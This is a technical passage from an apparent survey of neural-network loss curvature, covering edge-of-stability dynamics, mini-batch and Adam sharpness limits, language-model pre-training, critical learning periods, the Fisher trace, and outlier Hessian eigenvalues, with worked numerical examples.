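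2. Once y exceeds 20, the factor 1 − ηy is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows.
3. Once x is larger than 2 in size, ½x² exceeds 2 and y starts to fall. At x = 3, it falls by 0.25 per step.
4. Once y is below 20, x shrinks, and y eventually rises again.

At x = ±2 and y = 20, the two effects balance. The position x flips sign at every step and y doesn't move.

The same thing happens in a network with many parameters. Let S be the sharpness, u the top eigenvector and x the displacement along u from the midpoint of the oscillation. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

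∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S,

with every term evaluated at the midpoint. The second term produces the oscillation and cancels when x changes sign. The third term has the same sign on both sides, so every step also moves the parameters towards lower sharpness. A quadratic approximation leaves this term out.

### Central flows and Edge Flow

The exact oscillations can be chaotic, especially when several eigenvalues are at the limit. Cohen, Damian and colleagues therefore model only the averaged path, which they call a central flow. With one eigenvalue at the edge, it follows the gradient of the loss plus ½σ²∇S, where σ² is the average of x². Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness constant:

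σ² = 2α/β, where α = −∇L·∇S and β = ‖∇S‖².

Here α measures how strongly a downhill step raises sharpness, and β measures how strongly the oscillation can lower it. In the valley example, α is 2 and β is 1, so σ² is 4, which matches the swings of ±2.

The central flow, the averaged path of training, removes the part of the gradient that would raise sharpness and keeps the rest, so the loss along it falls steadily. The recorded loss is higher because it includes the oscillation, and a bump in it may come from the oscillation alone. In a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the actual parameters stayed close to the central flow, while a flow without the sharpness term drifted far away.

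The central flow assumes that sharpness stops at 2/η. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, derives this behaviour from three coupled equations for the centre, direction and size of the oscillation. The size x obeys

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x,

where one training step lasts a time η. If S is 1% above the limit, x grows by about 2% per step and needs roughly 700 steps to grow a millionfold. This explains why a loss spike can come long after sharpness crosses the limit.

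Edge Flow also reproduces the overshoot when sharpness first reaches the edge and the shrinking oscillations that follow. Each step of the simulation takes two gradients and one Hessian-vector product, about three times the computation of gradient descent according to Marion. The central flow takes more computation because each step requires finding the top eigenvectors and solving a separate optimization problem.

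### Mini-batches

With mini-batches, full-batch sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and smaller batches give lower plateaus. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity settles at 2/η. They call it batch sharpness and define it as

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²],

where g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on mini-batch B, and E is the average over random batches.

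In the two-example loss from the first section, ℓ₁ = 20w₁² and ℓ₂ = w₂², the full-batch sharpness is 20. At (1, 1), with one example per batch, the batch sharpness is 64,008/1,604, or 39.9. Each step multiplies w₁ by 1 − 40η if it uses the first example and leaves w₁ unchanged otherwise. The average of w₁² stays bounded only if η is at most 0.05. At that learning rate, the highest stable curvature is 2/η = 40. Full-batch gradient descent would be stable up to η = 0.1.

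Andreyev and Beneventano observed the plateau in several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. To test whether stability was the cause, they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size partway through training. Fluctuations in the loss wouldn't be enough evidence, because the loss always fluctuates when batches differ. Before batch sharpness had reached 2/η, the change only made these fluctuations larger. Afterwards, it triggered a catapult, a sudden surge in the loss followed by a recovery.

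Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why full-batch sharpness stays lower. Gradient noise keeps pushing the parameters along the top eigenvector, which adds to the oscillation and hence to the force that lowers sharpness. The oscillation can then keep a steady size only if each step damps it slightly, which requires a sharpness below 2/η. They estimate the gap as

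ηβσᵤ²/(4α),

where σᵤ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the top eigenvector, and α and β are as in the central flow, except that β excludes the part of ∇S along u. In the valley example with η = 0.1, a noise variance of 80 gives a gap of 1, so sharpness settles at about 19. Doubling the batch size roughly halves the variance and the gap.

The formula agreed with measurements on several networks trained on CIFAR-10, although its derivation assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the limit. The formula implies that full-batch sharpness can change at a fixed learning rate and batch size if the gradient noise or the strength of progressive sharpening changes. A shift in the gap between sharpness and the limit might therefore carry information about learning, but interpreting it would also require measuring the noise variance.

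Momentum makes the effect of batch size much larger. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) found that batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − β₁)/η for small batches and 2(1 + β₁)/η for large ones, where β₁ is the momentum constant and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.005 and β₁ = 0.9, these levels are 40 and 760, compared with 400 without momentum. On 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batch sharpness settled near the lower level for batches of up to 16 and between the two levels for a broad range of larger batches. Increasing the batch size during training could therefore raise sharpness many times over, even at a constant learning rate.

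For small batches, momentum acts like a larger learning rate, η/(1 − β₁), which explains the lower level. The experiments covered fairly simple image tasks with a squared-error loss. The study averages the curvature ratio over batches instead of dividing one average by another. This makes batch sharpness 21 instead of 39.9 in the two-example loss above, so values from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

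### Adam

For Adam, the preconditioned sharpness is the quantity that settles. In full-batch training with β₁ = 0.9, it settles at 38/η. Kalra and colleagues extend the limit to weight decay of strength γ:

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁).

With η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 1,999.9 × 19, or about 37,998. Without weight decay it would be 38,000, so this amount of decay barely changes it. Lowering β₁ to 0.8 reduces the limit to about 17,999, while lowering η to 0.0001 raises it to about 380,000.

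The raw sharpness usually keeps rising after Adam reaches its edge of stability. In their 2022 study of adaptive optimizers, Cohen and colleagues found a repeating cycle in 200 steps of training at a small learning rate. When the preconditioned sharpness crosses the limit, the parameters oscillate and the gradients grow. Larger gradients increase the preconditioner, which lowers the preconditioned sharpness and ends the oscillation, but the raw curvature remains. If the preconditioner doubles along some direction, Adam can remain stable with twice as much raw curvature there.

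When Adam's preconditioner was frozen, the raw sharpness mostly stopped rising at the edge of stability, which supports the idea that the changing preconditioner lets ordinary Adam continue into sharper regions. With ordinary Adam at a larger learning rate η, the raw and preconditioned sharpness both fell after training crossed the edge, as they do in a catapult. Training ended at sharper solutions with a smaller η or with a smaller β₂, which makes the preconditioner adapt faster.

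Mini-batches lower the plateau for Adam as well. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) measured this on ResNet-32, an image classifier, with batches of 1,000. Late in training, the preconditioned sharpness was 16% to 27% of 38/η, but it still changed in proportion to 1/η. A preconditioned version of batch sharpness settled at about 3/η to 4/η. These measurements do not establish where the stability limit lies for Adam with mini-batches.

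### Language models

Most large training runs vary the learning rate. Kalra and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers on a schedule with a warmup, a constant stage and a final decay. The preconditioned sharpness fell as the learning rate rose during warmup, stayed at the limit during the constant stage and rose again during the decay. Critical sharpness followed the same course at a somewhat lower level.

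Their measurements on OLMo-2 7B covered both stages of its training. Pre-training used 4 trillion tokens, and the learning rate warmed up over 2,000 steps and then gradually decayed. Critical sharpness fell rapidly early in training and then rose for the rest of it. The rise continued through mid-training, which used a further 50 billion tokens of more selective data while the learning rate fell to zero.

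This was the first demonstration of progressive sharpening in a language model of that size. However, one would expect this rise in sharpness from the learning rate schedule alone. The schedule was a cosine curve designed to reach a tenth of the peak rate at 5 trillion tokens, but training stopped at 4 trillion. By then the learning rate had fallen to about 19% of its peak, which raises the stability limit more than fivefold. In mid-training, the data changed while the learning rate continued to fall, so the sharpness curve cannot separate their effects.

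Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested more directly whether training is at the edge. They took a checkpoint, replaced the loss with its local quadratic approximation and simulated training at different learning rates. They added a penalty to cancel negative curvature, which would otherwise make the simulation diverge at every learning rate. The critical learning rate factor is the lowest learning rate at which the parameters diverged, divided by the learning rate used in training. A value near 1 means that training is at the edge.

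The team examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. The factor was close to 1 at many of these checkpoints. After a moderate cut in the learning rate, it rose above 1 and could later return to near 1. After a large cut, it stayed well above 1 for the rest of the run. A very high peak learning rate of 0.04 led to a factor of about 0.1 and a worse final loss.

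With small batches, the simulations stayed stable at every learning rate tested, which suggested that these runs were not at the edge. Meterez and colleagues dispute this because the simulations lasted at most 50 steps and so covered very few tokens when batches were small. Their own simulations used up to 10% of the training tokens and varied the learning rate and batch size together. A model with 150 million parameters trained within a factor of 2 of the edge at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024.

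At the two smaller batch sizes, stability depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, as it would if noise caused the instability. At a batch size of 1,024, it depended mainly on the learning rate. The longer simulations are a fairer test of small batches, though they cover only one model size. Both groups agree that runs can leave the edge of stability as the learning rate decays. Meterez and colleagues found that curvature then starts to grow again.

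### What sharpness can still reveal

At the edge of stability, sharpness mainly reflects the learning rate, the optimizer and the batch size, so a change in any of them can look like a transition. Sharpness might also stay flat during a real change, because if a new mechanism in the network increased curvature, stronger oscillations would counteract the increase.

When a run reaches the edge still depends on the network and the task, which affect how fast curvature builds up. It also depends strongly on η. If sharpness grows steadily from near zero with distance travelled along a fixed path, halving η makes the run take about four times as many steps to reach the edge, because the limit doubles and each step covers half the distance. Arrival times are therefore comparable only between runs with the same optimizer settings.

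It can also be informative when sharpness leaves the edge at a constant learning rate. In the central-flow model, this happens when α turns negative, meaning that moving downhill has begun to lower sharpness. The late drop in sharpness with cross-entropy shows that the model's growing confidence can also cause such a fall.

The number of eigenvalues at the limit can change while the top one stays there. In the vision transformer that Cohen, Damian and colleagues studied, one eigenvalue was at the limit from about step 2,900 to step 3,600, when a second joined it. They could count the oscillating directions by projecting the gradient onto each top eigenvector, since the gradient is large along a direction of oscillation. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, only the space spanned by their eigenvectors is well defined, so a rotation of one eigenvector within that space is not evidence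 of a change in the network.

The size of the oscillations gives some information that the level of sharpness does not. In full-batch training, σ² = 2α/β, so a stronger tendency to sharpen produces larger oscillations if β stays the same. With mini-batches, gradient noise adds to the oscillations and makes them harder to interpret.

Dividing sharpness by its limit removes much of the dependence on the learning rate. This normalized sharpness is ηS/2 for gradient descent and, for Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and negligible weight decay, η/38 times the preconditioned sharpness. The critical learning rate factor serves a similar purpose but also accounts for batch noise. Normalized sharpness still has to readjust after the schedule changes the learning rate. When Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300, it dropped from 1 to 0.67 and then climbed back to 1. A matched run with the same schedule but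 no transition would show the same drop and recovery.

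## What does curvature do early in training, and does it mark a critical period?

Curvature often changes fastest near the start of training. Depending on the network and the optimizer, it may rise, collapse within ten steps, or fall and then rise. Early training is also when flawed data can do permanent damage, and one measure of curvature peaks at about the time networks are most vulnerable to it. Experiments so far do not establish that this peak causes the vulnerability.

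### The break-even point

A year before Cohen and colleagues described the edge of stability, Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues proposed a similar account for mini-batches in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They tracked the sharpness and the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance K, the average of (gᵢ − g)(gᵢ − g)ᵀ over the training examples. The trace of K is the total variance of the per-example gradients. In the two-example loss from the first section, the largest eigenvalue of K at (1, 1) is 401, and its eigenvector lies almost exactly along w₁, the steep direction.

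Their model assumes that the top eigenvectors of K and the Hessian coincide and that the two eigenvalues rise together for as long as training is stable. Along this direction, the loss is quadratic and training is stable if

(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²(N − B)/(B(N − 1)) ≤ 1,

where λ is the sharpness, s² is the variance of the curvature across examples, N is the number of examples and B is the batch size. The break-even point is the first moment at which the left side reaches 1. From then on, the model allows no further rise in either eigenvalue.

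With full batches, the second term is zero and the limit is the usual 2/η. Smaller batches lower the limit. If s equals λ and the dataset is large, the limit is 2/(η(1 + 1/B)). At η = 0.01, this is 100 for single examples and about 182 for batches of 10. Sharpness that starts low and rises reaches a lower limit earlier.

Two conjectures follow from the model. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch should lower the peak sharpness and peak gradient variance of the whole run. Either change should also make the eigenvalues more equal, because the stability condition limits only the steepest direction.

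Experiments with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 were consistent with this. Raising η from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the maximum sharpness from 211 to 26 (slightly above 2/η in both cases) and the top eigenvalue of K from 3.30 to 0.68. The ratio of the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of K to the largest rose from 0.24 to 0.37. Training with batches of 10 instead of 100 roughly halved the maximum trace of K, measured with the same batch size for both runs. The learning rate had the same effects on K in BERT during fine-tuning and in an image classifier on ImageNet.

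On CIFAR-10, both top eigenvalues peaked when training accuracy was near 60%. A tenfold change in the learning rate η changed the height of that peak eightfold, which is a reason to doubt that the peak marks a developmental milestone.

### The catapult phase

The break-even model starts from a stable point. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied what happens when the initial curvature λ₀ is already above 2/η. They solved a network with one hidden layer of n units, no nonlinearity and a single training example whose correct output is 0. Its output f and curvature λ follow

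f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)f and λ ← λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

Here λ is the top eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the network's outputs. In wide networks, λ is close to the sharpness.

In the lazy phase, below η = 2/λ₀, the output shrinks to zero and λ barely moves. Above 4/λ₀, training diverges. The catapult phase lies between these two thresholds. With n = 1,000, η = 1.5, λ₀ = 2 and f = 1, the output roughly doubles at each of the first few steps, and the loss, ½f², climbs from 0.5 to about 185 in five steps. By then f² is large enough for the second equation to reduce λ substantially, and after eight steps λ has dropped to 0.17 and the loss to 1.8. Training then converges in a much flatter region than where it began.

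In real networks trained with a squared-error loss, the initial surge lasted fewer than 10 steps. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, could be trained at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀. For a fixed number of steps, test accuracy was highest in the catapult phase, but that comparison favours large learning rates because small ones leave the network close to where it started. When the learning rate times the number of steps was held constant, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached similar accuracy at all learning rates up to the maximum, whatever its curvature.

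A catapult produces a loss spike and a lasting drop in curvature, but the drop alone is not evidence that the network has learned anything new.

### Critical learning periods

In animals, a critical period is a stretch of early life in which poor sensory input does permanent harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. They blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. After training on the blurred images for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training set), they switched to the original images for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times the normal level.

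To find when training was most sensitive, the team blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied when the blur began. The blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began late. The effect also appeared with Adam and with a constant learning rate, so a decaying learning rate can't be the whole explanation. Turning the images upside down or shuffling the labels did no lasting harm, even early on, and replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them.

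In a network trained normally, the trace of the Fisher information matrix (the Fisher trace) rose quickly, then fell once test accuracy began to level off. Sensitivity to blur closely followed the Fisher trace during training. The norm and covariance of the ordinary gradients showed no clear trend.

### How the Fisher matrix relates to the Hessian

The Fisher matrix is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss on an input whose label is sampled from the network's own predicted probabilities. Its trace is the average squared norm of these gradients, so estimating the trace takes only ordinary backward passes on sampled labels, with no Hessian-vector products.

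For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. It approaches the full Hessian as the predicted probabilities approach the true label frequencies. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2020) found that the traces of the Fisher matrix and the Hessian stay close during training on image tasks.

A model with one parameter w shows why the Fisher trace and the ordinary gradient can behave differently. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The Fisher matrix and the Hessian both equal p(1 − p), while the squared gradient for the correct label is (1 − p)². All three are 0.25 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1, where the model is confidently wrong, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian are 0.09 and the squared gradient is 0.81. At p = 0.9, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian are again 0.09,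 but the squared gradient is only 0.01.

The Fisher trace in this model shrinks whenever predictions become more confident. Some of the decline that Achille and colleagues observed may therefore come from rising confidence, which also causes the late drop in sharpness with cross-entropy, rather than from a loss of the ability to adapt.

### Does the peak cause the critical period?

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues tested the effect of early curvature by intervening on it. A learning rate 10 to 30 times below the best one led to a high Fisher trace early in training and to worse test accuracy. They then penalized the squared norm of the mini-batch gradient, computed with labels drawn from the model, a quantity that tracks the Fisher trace. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the low learning rate reduced test accuracy from 76.9% to 71.3%, and adding the penalty raised it to 79.7%.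 Starting the penalty at a later epoch gave significantly worse results.

Early curvature also had lasting effects. Two networks trained for 20 epochs, one with strong regularization and the other with weak regularization, and then eight copies of each continued with weak regularization. Copies of the network with the lower Fisher trace at epoch 20 tended to end in flatter minima.

These results support a causal role for something the penalty changes, but the Fisher trace may not be what matters most. Penalizing the gradient with respect to the input image also lowered the early trace, but generally recovered less accuracy. The Fisher penalty also slowed learning on wrongly labelled examples more than on correctly labelled ones. When a quarter of the labels in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, were random, the penalty raised a VGG network's test accuracy from 41.7% to 60.2%.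 Less memorization could therefore explain the benefit without any direct effect of curvature.

A higher peak in the Fisher trace can also accompany better test accuracy. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched weight decay and data augmentation on or off at different times during 200 epochs of training. Stopping either one after about 100 epochs did not reduce accuracy. Delaying weight decay by 50 epochs raised the test error from 5% to 7%, even though the network then trained with weight decay until the end. Weight decay increased the Fisher peak, and the height of the peak correlated with test accuracy across these runs (0.92). The final Fisher trace had a correlation of only 0.29, which was not statistically significant.

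Rescaling may explain part of this reversal. The networks in that comparison normally contain batch normalization, which makes their outputs independent of the overall size of the preceding weights. Halving those weights doubles their gradients and quadruples their contribution to the Fisher trace without changing any prediction. Weight decay shrinks weights, so it can raise the peak whether or not it helps the network learn.

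The height of the peak is therefore a poor indicator of how well early training went. Its timing fits the critical period better, but timing alone does not establish a cause. Upside-down images did no harm, which also shows that a high Fisher trace does not make a network vulnerable to every change in its data.

The distribution of the trace across layers is more specific. Achille and colleagues found that in networks trained on blurred images for 100 epochs, the trace was concentrated in the upper layers and stayed there after the blur ended. When they removed the blur earlier, the middle layers partly recovered their usual share. Training on upside-down images did not change the distribution. To test causation directly, researchers could shift when the trace peaks, for instance with a Fisher penalty, and check whether the period of sensitivity to blur shifts too.

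The connection with the break-even point is even weaker. In the runs of Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, the Fisher trace peaked within 2 to 7 epochs, well before sensitivity to blur peaked around epoch 30, although the two sets of experiments used different networks and learning rates. The break-even study leaves any link with critical periods to future work.

### Early flattening in language models

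Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that the sharpness of language models with 93 million and 170 million parameters was extremely low at initialization, jumped after the first update and then fell steeply. Their plots start after the first update and show only the fall. The same fall appeared in GPT-2, in models with 270 million and 530 million parameters, and with two other optimizers.

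The team used this fall in curvature to explain why training needs a warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually to its peak. When they shortened the warmup to 16 updates, the loss spiked or stalled near the end of the warmup, and higher peak learning rates gave larger spikes. After 16 updates of a 1,024-update warmup, the learning rate is only 1/64 of its peak, so the stability limit on curvature is 64 times higher than at the end of the short warmup. The longer warmup gives curvature time to fall before the limit drops.

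The spikes also occurred with Muon, an optimizer that is usually more stable than Adam, so a peculiarity of Adam is unlikely to explain them. The best warmup length grew in proportion to the peak learning rate from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁻⁸, then stayed at 1,024 updates at 2⁻⁷.

### Early flattening and later sharpening

The fall in sharpness and progressive sharpening can occur one after the other, although Zhou and colleagues present them as contrary. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) reports that sharpness first fell and then gradually rose in a 70-million-parameter language model trained with stochastic gradient descent, without Adam's rescaling. At the highest learning rate shown, it finally oscillated around 2/η. Sharpness began to rise at the same loss for every learning rate, which suggests that the switch depends on how much the model has learned. According to Liao and colleagues, earlier theoretical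 work derived the same sequence for a two-layer linear network, with a flat stretch between the fall and the rise.

Some networks skip the initial fall in sharpness. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) traces the difference to α, which measures how strongly a downhill step raises sharpness. Networks with large initial outputs tend to start in sharp regions with negative α, so they flatten first. Networks with small initial outputs start in flat regions and sharpen immediately. Standard transformers are in the second group because of their normalization layers, and removing the last of these layers moves them to the first group. This fits the tiny initial sharpness that Zhou and colleagues measured, but not the steep fall after the first update.

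Early curvature also depends on how it is measured. Zhou and colleagues plotted the raw sharpness, but their stability condition uses the preconditioned sharpness. The two can differ greatly at the start of training. For example, if a direction has a curvature of 0.01 and gradients around 0.00001, Adam divides by the gradient size, so the preconditioned curvature is about 1,000. Kalra and Barkeshli found that Adam's preconditioned sharpness typically starts high, even with large batches. They lowered it by starting Adam's second moment at the first squared gradient instead of zero, which allowed higher learning rates. In OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness, which measures curvature along the update, fell early in training and rose later.

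Learning rate warmup can itself reduce sharpness. As the learning rate rises, the stability limit drops until it meets the sharpness and triggers a catapult, in which the loss spikes and sharpness falls. Kalra and Barkeshli found that small catapults recur for the rest of the warmup if sharpness is naturally rising, but that if it is naturally falling, there are only a few separate ones, or none when the warmup is long enough. Zhou and colleagues measured the fall in sharpness in runs with the 16-update warmup, so instability may have caused part of it. Repeating the measurement at a learning rate too low to cause spikes would show how much flattening happens without them.

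After warmup, batch size and learning rate decay continue to affect the curvature. Zhou and colleagues held the learning rate constant and found that batches of 0.49 million tokens led to wider basins than batches of 7.8 million. Rofin and colleagues applied their perturbation proxy to checkpoints of five language models and found that the proxy rose as the learning rate decayed.

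## Where do the outlying eigenvalues come from, and do new ones mark new features?

In a trained classifier, the sharpness is usually one of a small group of large eigenvalues, called outliers, that are separated from a bulk of eigenvalues near zero. There are often about as many outliers as classes. If each outlier reflected something the network had learned, a new one appearing during training could mark a transition.

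Levent Sagun and colleagues described this shape in 2016 and 2017, in networks with only thousands of parameters. In 2019, Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues followed the whole spectrum through training and studied how architecture and drops in the learning rate affect it. In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, Papyan (2020) found the same shape in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters. Its spectrum had about ten outliers on datasets with ten classes.

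### Splitting the Hessian in two

Suppose a network computes a list of scores z, one per class, and the loss ℓ depends on the parameters only through z. By the chain rule, the gradient is Jᵀ∇ℓ, where J contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters and ∇ℓ contains the derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. Both factors depend on the parameters, so differentiating again gives two terms:

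H = Jᵀ(∇²ℓ)J + Σ_c (∂ℓ/∂z_c)∇²z_c.

The average of the first term over all examples is the Gauss–Newton matrix G, and the average of the second is the residual R. With cross-entropy loss, ∂ℓ/∂z_c is the predicted probability of class c, minus 1 if c is the correct class, so R tends to shrink as predictions improve. G has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, so any negative curvature comes from R.

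The earlier example loss, ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², shows how the balance between G and R can shift. At (0, 0), G is zero and R has eigenvalues 1 and −1. At (0.5, 0.5), the full Hessian has eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.25. At the solution (1, 1), R is zero and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so the initially symmetric spectrum now has a single positive outlier. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (Gabdullin, 2025) describes a similar change in image classifiers, whose spectra are symmetric at initialization and develop large positive outliers during training.

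### Why there are about as many outliers as classes

Papyan splits G further by asking what gradient each example would have if its label were different. For an example of class c, let g_c′ be its gradient under the label c′. With cross-entropy loss, G equals the Fisher matrix, which is the average over examples of

Σ_c′ p_c′ g_c′g_c′ᵀ,

where p_c′ is the probability that the network gives to c′. Averaging g_c′ over the examples of class c gives a cross-class mean for each pair of class and label. Averaging these over the wrong labels gives a single class mean for c. All the averages use the network's probabilities as weights. The result is

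G = G_class + G_cross + G_within + G_own.

G_class comes from the class means, G_cross from the differences between cross-class means and their class mean, and G_within from the differences between individual examples and their cross-class mean. G_own comes from the mean gradients under the correct labels, which are close to zero at the end of training. With C classes, G_class has at most C nonzero eigenvalues and G_cross has at most C(C − 2). For ten classes, these limits are 10 and 80.

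Class-mean gradients produce outlying eigenvalues because they add up across examples. For example, 5,000 gradients might each consist of a shared vector with squared length 1 and an individual part with squared length 100, with the shared vector and individual parts all at right angles to one another. The average of ggᵀ then has one eigenvalue of 1.02 and 4,999 of 0.02. The shared part produces an outlier even though it makes up only about 1% of each gradient's squared length. C classes with different mean gradients give about C outliers, or C − 1 if the means sum to zero.

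Papyan tested this explanation with what he calls knock-outs, removing one component at a time and recomputing the spectrum. In VGG11 trained on MNIST handwritten digits, removing G eliminated the outliers, while removing R greatly shrank the bulk. On CIFAR-10, removing G_class from G eliminated the ten outliers, removing G_cross eliminated a small separate group of eigenvalues, and removing G_within eliminated the main bulk.

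The knock-outs are informative because Papyan computed the class means from labels and predictions, without using the eigenvectors, whereas subtracting the largest part of any matrix would remove its outliers. The small group from G_cross separated from the bulk as training continued, but merged with it when the measurement used more examples. A new group of eigenvalues could therefore reflect the sample size.

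### A ten-class example

*Hessian Surgery* reports the top Hessian eigenvalues of a ResNet-50 classifier pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Ten Lanczos steps on 128 images gave 828.6, 577.8, 310.7, 243.5, 153.2, 112.5, 58.9 and 20.5, followed by a value near zero and −1.1. The smallest of the first eight is about 1,500 times the median bulk eigenvalue of 0.0134, so the network has eight clear outliers, slightly fewer than the nine or ten expected from the class-mean argument.

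*Hessian Surgery* treats the ninth value as a weak outlier from the average gradient over all classes, although Papyan's general scheme attributes the largest outlier to that average. The ten-step Lanczos run may also have been too short to show a ninth outlier, because in exact arithmetic the ninth-largest Lanczos value can't exceed the true ninth eigenvalue but can fall well below it.

The top eigenvalue also varied by a factor of about 1.5 between runs on the same network, although the ratios between eigenvalues were stable. A difference of that size between two checkpoints could therefore be noise.

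The outliers do not match the classes one to one. Moving the weights in one direction along the top eigenvector improved accuracy on cats, frogs and dogs but reduced it on planes and horses. Moving them orthogonally to the nine leading eigenvectors changed each class's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. This tested very few of the millions of bulk directions, so others could still affect accuracy.

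### Outliers that emerge during training

Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks*, proved results about outlying eigenvalues in two tasks. In one, a single-layer network learns to tell k clusters of points apart. Each class's block of the Hessian has k outliers from the start, so their number doesn't change as the network learns.

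The other task is a version of XOR that requires a hidden layer. It has two classes, each made up of two clusters on opposite sides of the origin. At initialization, the output layer's block of the Hessian has one outlier because the hidden units' outputs are never negative. During training, the first layer aligns with the cluster centres, and the output layer's block develops four outliers, matching the number of clusters rather than the number of classes.

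Some runs ended with a worse classifier and fewer outliers, and the number of outliers matched the number of clusters the network could distinguish. These runs are useful controls because they differ from the successful ones only in their random start. Ben Arous and colleagues suggest using the number of outliers to decide when to stop training, which requires knowing how many clusters the data contain.

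An outlier can appear suddenly even when the underlying feature grows gradually. Adding a signal of strength s in one direction to a large symmetric random matrix with eigenvalues between −2 and 2 leaves the largest eigenvalue at 2 until s reaches 1, after which it is s + 1/s. A signal of 0.9 therefore produces no outlier, while one of 1.2 gives an eigenvalue of 2.03 and one of 2 gives 2.5. Ben Arous and colleagues compare the emergence of outliers in XOR to this threshold effect.

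Their proofs assume well-separated Gaussian clusters and training that uses each example once. The results apply after an initial period of training, so they don't show whether outliers appear before accuracy improves.

### Does learning happen in the outlier directions?

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient soon lies almost entirely in the space spanned by the top k Hessian eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. This top subspace changed little after about the first 100 steps, while the space spanned by the next k eigenvectors kept changing. They suggested that most learning might therefore happen in the top subspace.

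To check many networks cheaply, they also measured the overlap

gᵀHg / (‖g‖‖Hg‖),

which takes one Hessian-vector product and is close to 1 when the gradient lies mostly in the top subspace. It was about 0.96 for networks trained on MNIST, and still 0.86 when the labels were random. Alignment on the training data therefore doesn't show that a network has learned features that generalize.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested the suggestion on small networks trained on images and text. Once the gradient lay almost entirely in the top subspace, they projected every later update onto that subspace. The loss stopped falling, even though one image classifier had reached only about 53% training accuracy. When they instead removed the top-subspace part of every update, training worked as well as before.

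They explain this with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), so more than 99% of its squared length lies along x. But y accounts for 0.125 of the total loss of 0.175, so updates along x alone can't reduce the loss below 0.125. Mini-batch noise keeps pushing x slightly away from zero, and the steep curvature turns each small displacement into a large gradient.

When Song and colleagues switched from mini-batches to full batches at a small learning rate, the alignment quickly vanished, and it returned when they switched in the other direction. The two methods followed almost the same path through parameter space, so a jump in alignment can come from batch noise alone. At the edge of stability, oscillation along the steep directions produces alignment even with full batches.

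*BSFA* (2025) found that the size of the top-subspace part of the update mainly affects stability, while the size of the bulk part affects training speed. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeated the projection test in training where several workers periodically average their models, and again only bulk updates sustained progress. However, in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained from the start without the top-subspace part often diverged at larger learning rates.

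*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that training confined to the "bulk" fails unless the subspace is very large. This looks like the opposite result, but the two findings don't conflict because the paper defines the bulk using the training Jacobian, which describes how the final parameters depend on the initial ones.

Outliers can respond to learning in the bulk. Song and colleagues found that updates restricted to the bulk raised sharpness faster than ordinary training did, while updates restricted to the top subspace lowered it.

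### What changes in language models

A language model's classes are the tokens it can predict, often tens of thousands of them with very unequal frequencies. Papyan's analysis assumes that all classes are equally common. If the argument also holds for unequal classes, each token contributes to G_class in proportion to its frequency, other things being equal. With frequency proportional to 1/rank in a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the outliers for the most common and rarest tokens would differ by a factor of 8,192, and those for rare tokens could fall within the bulk.

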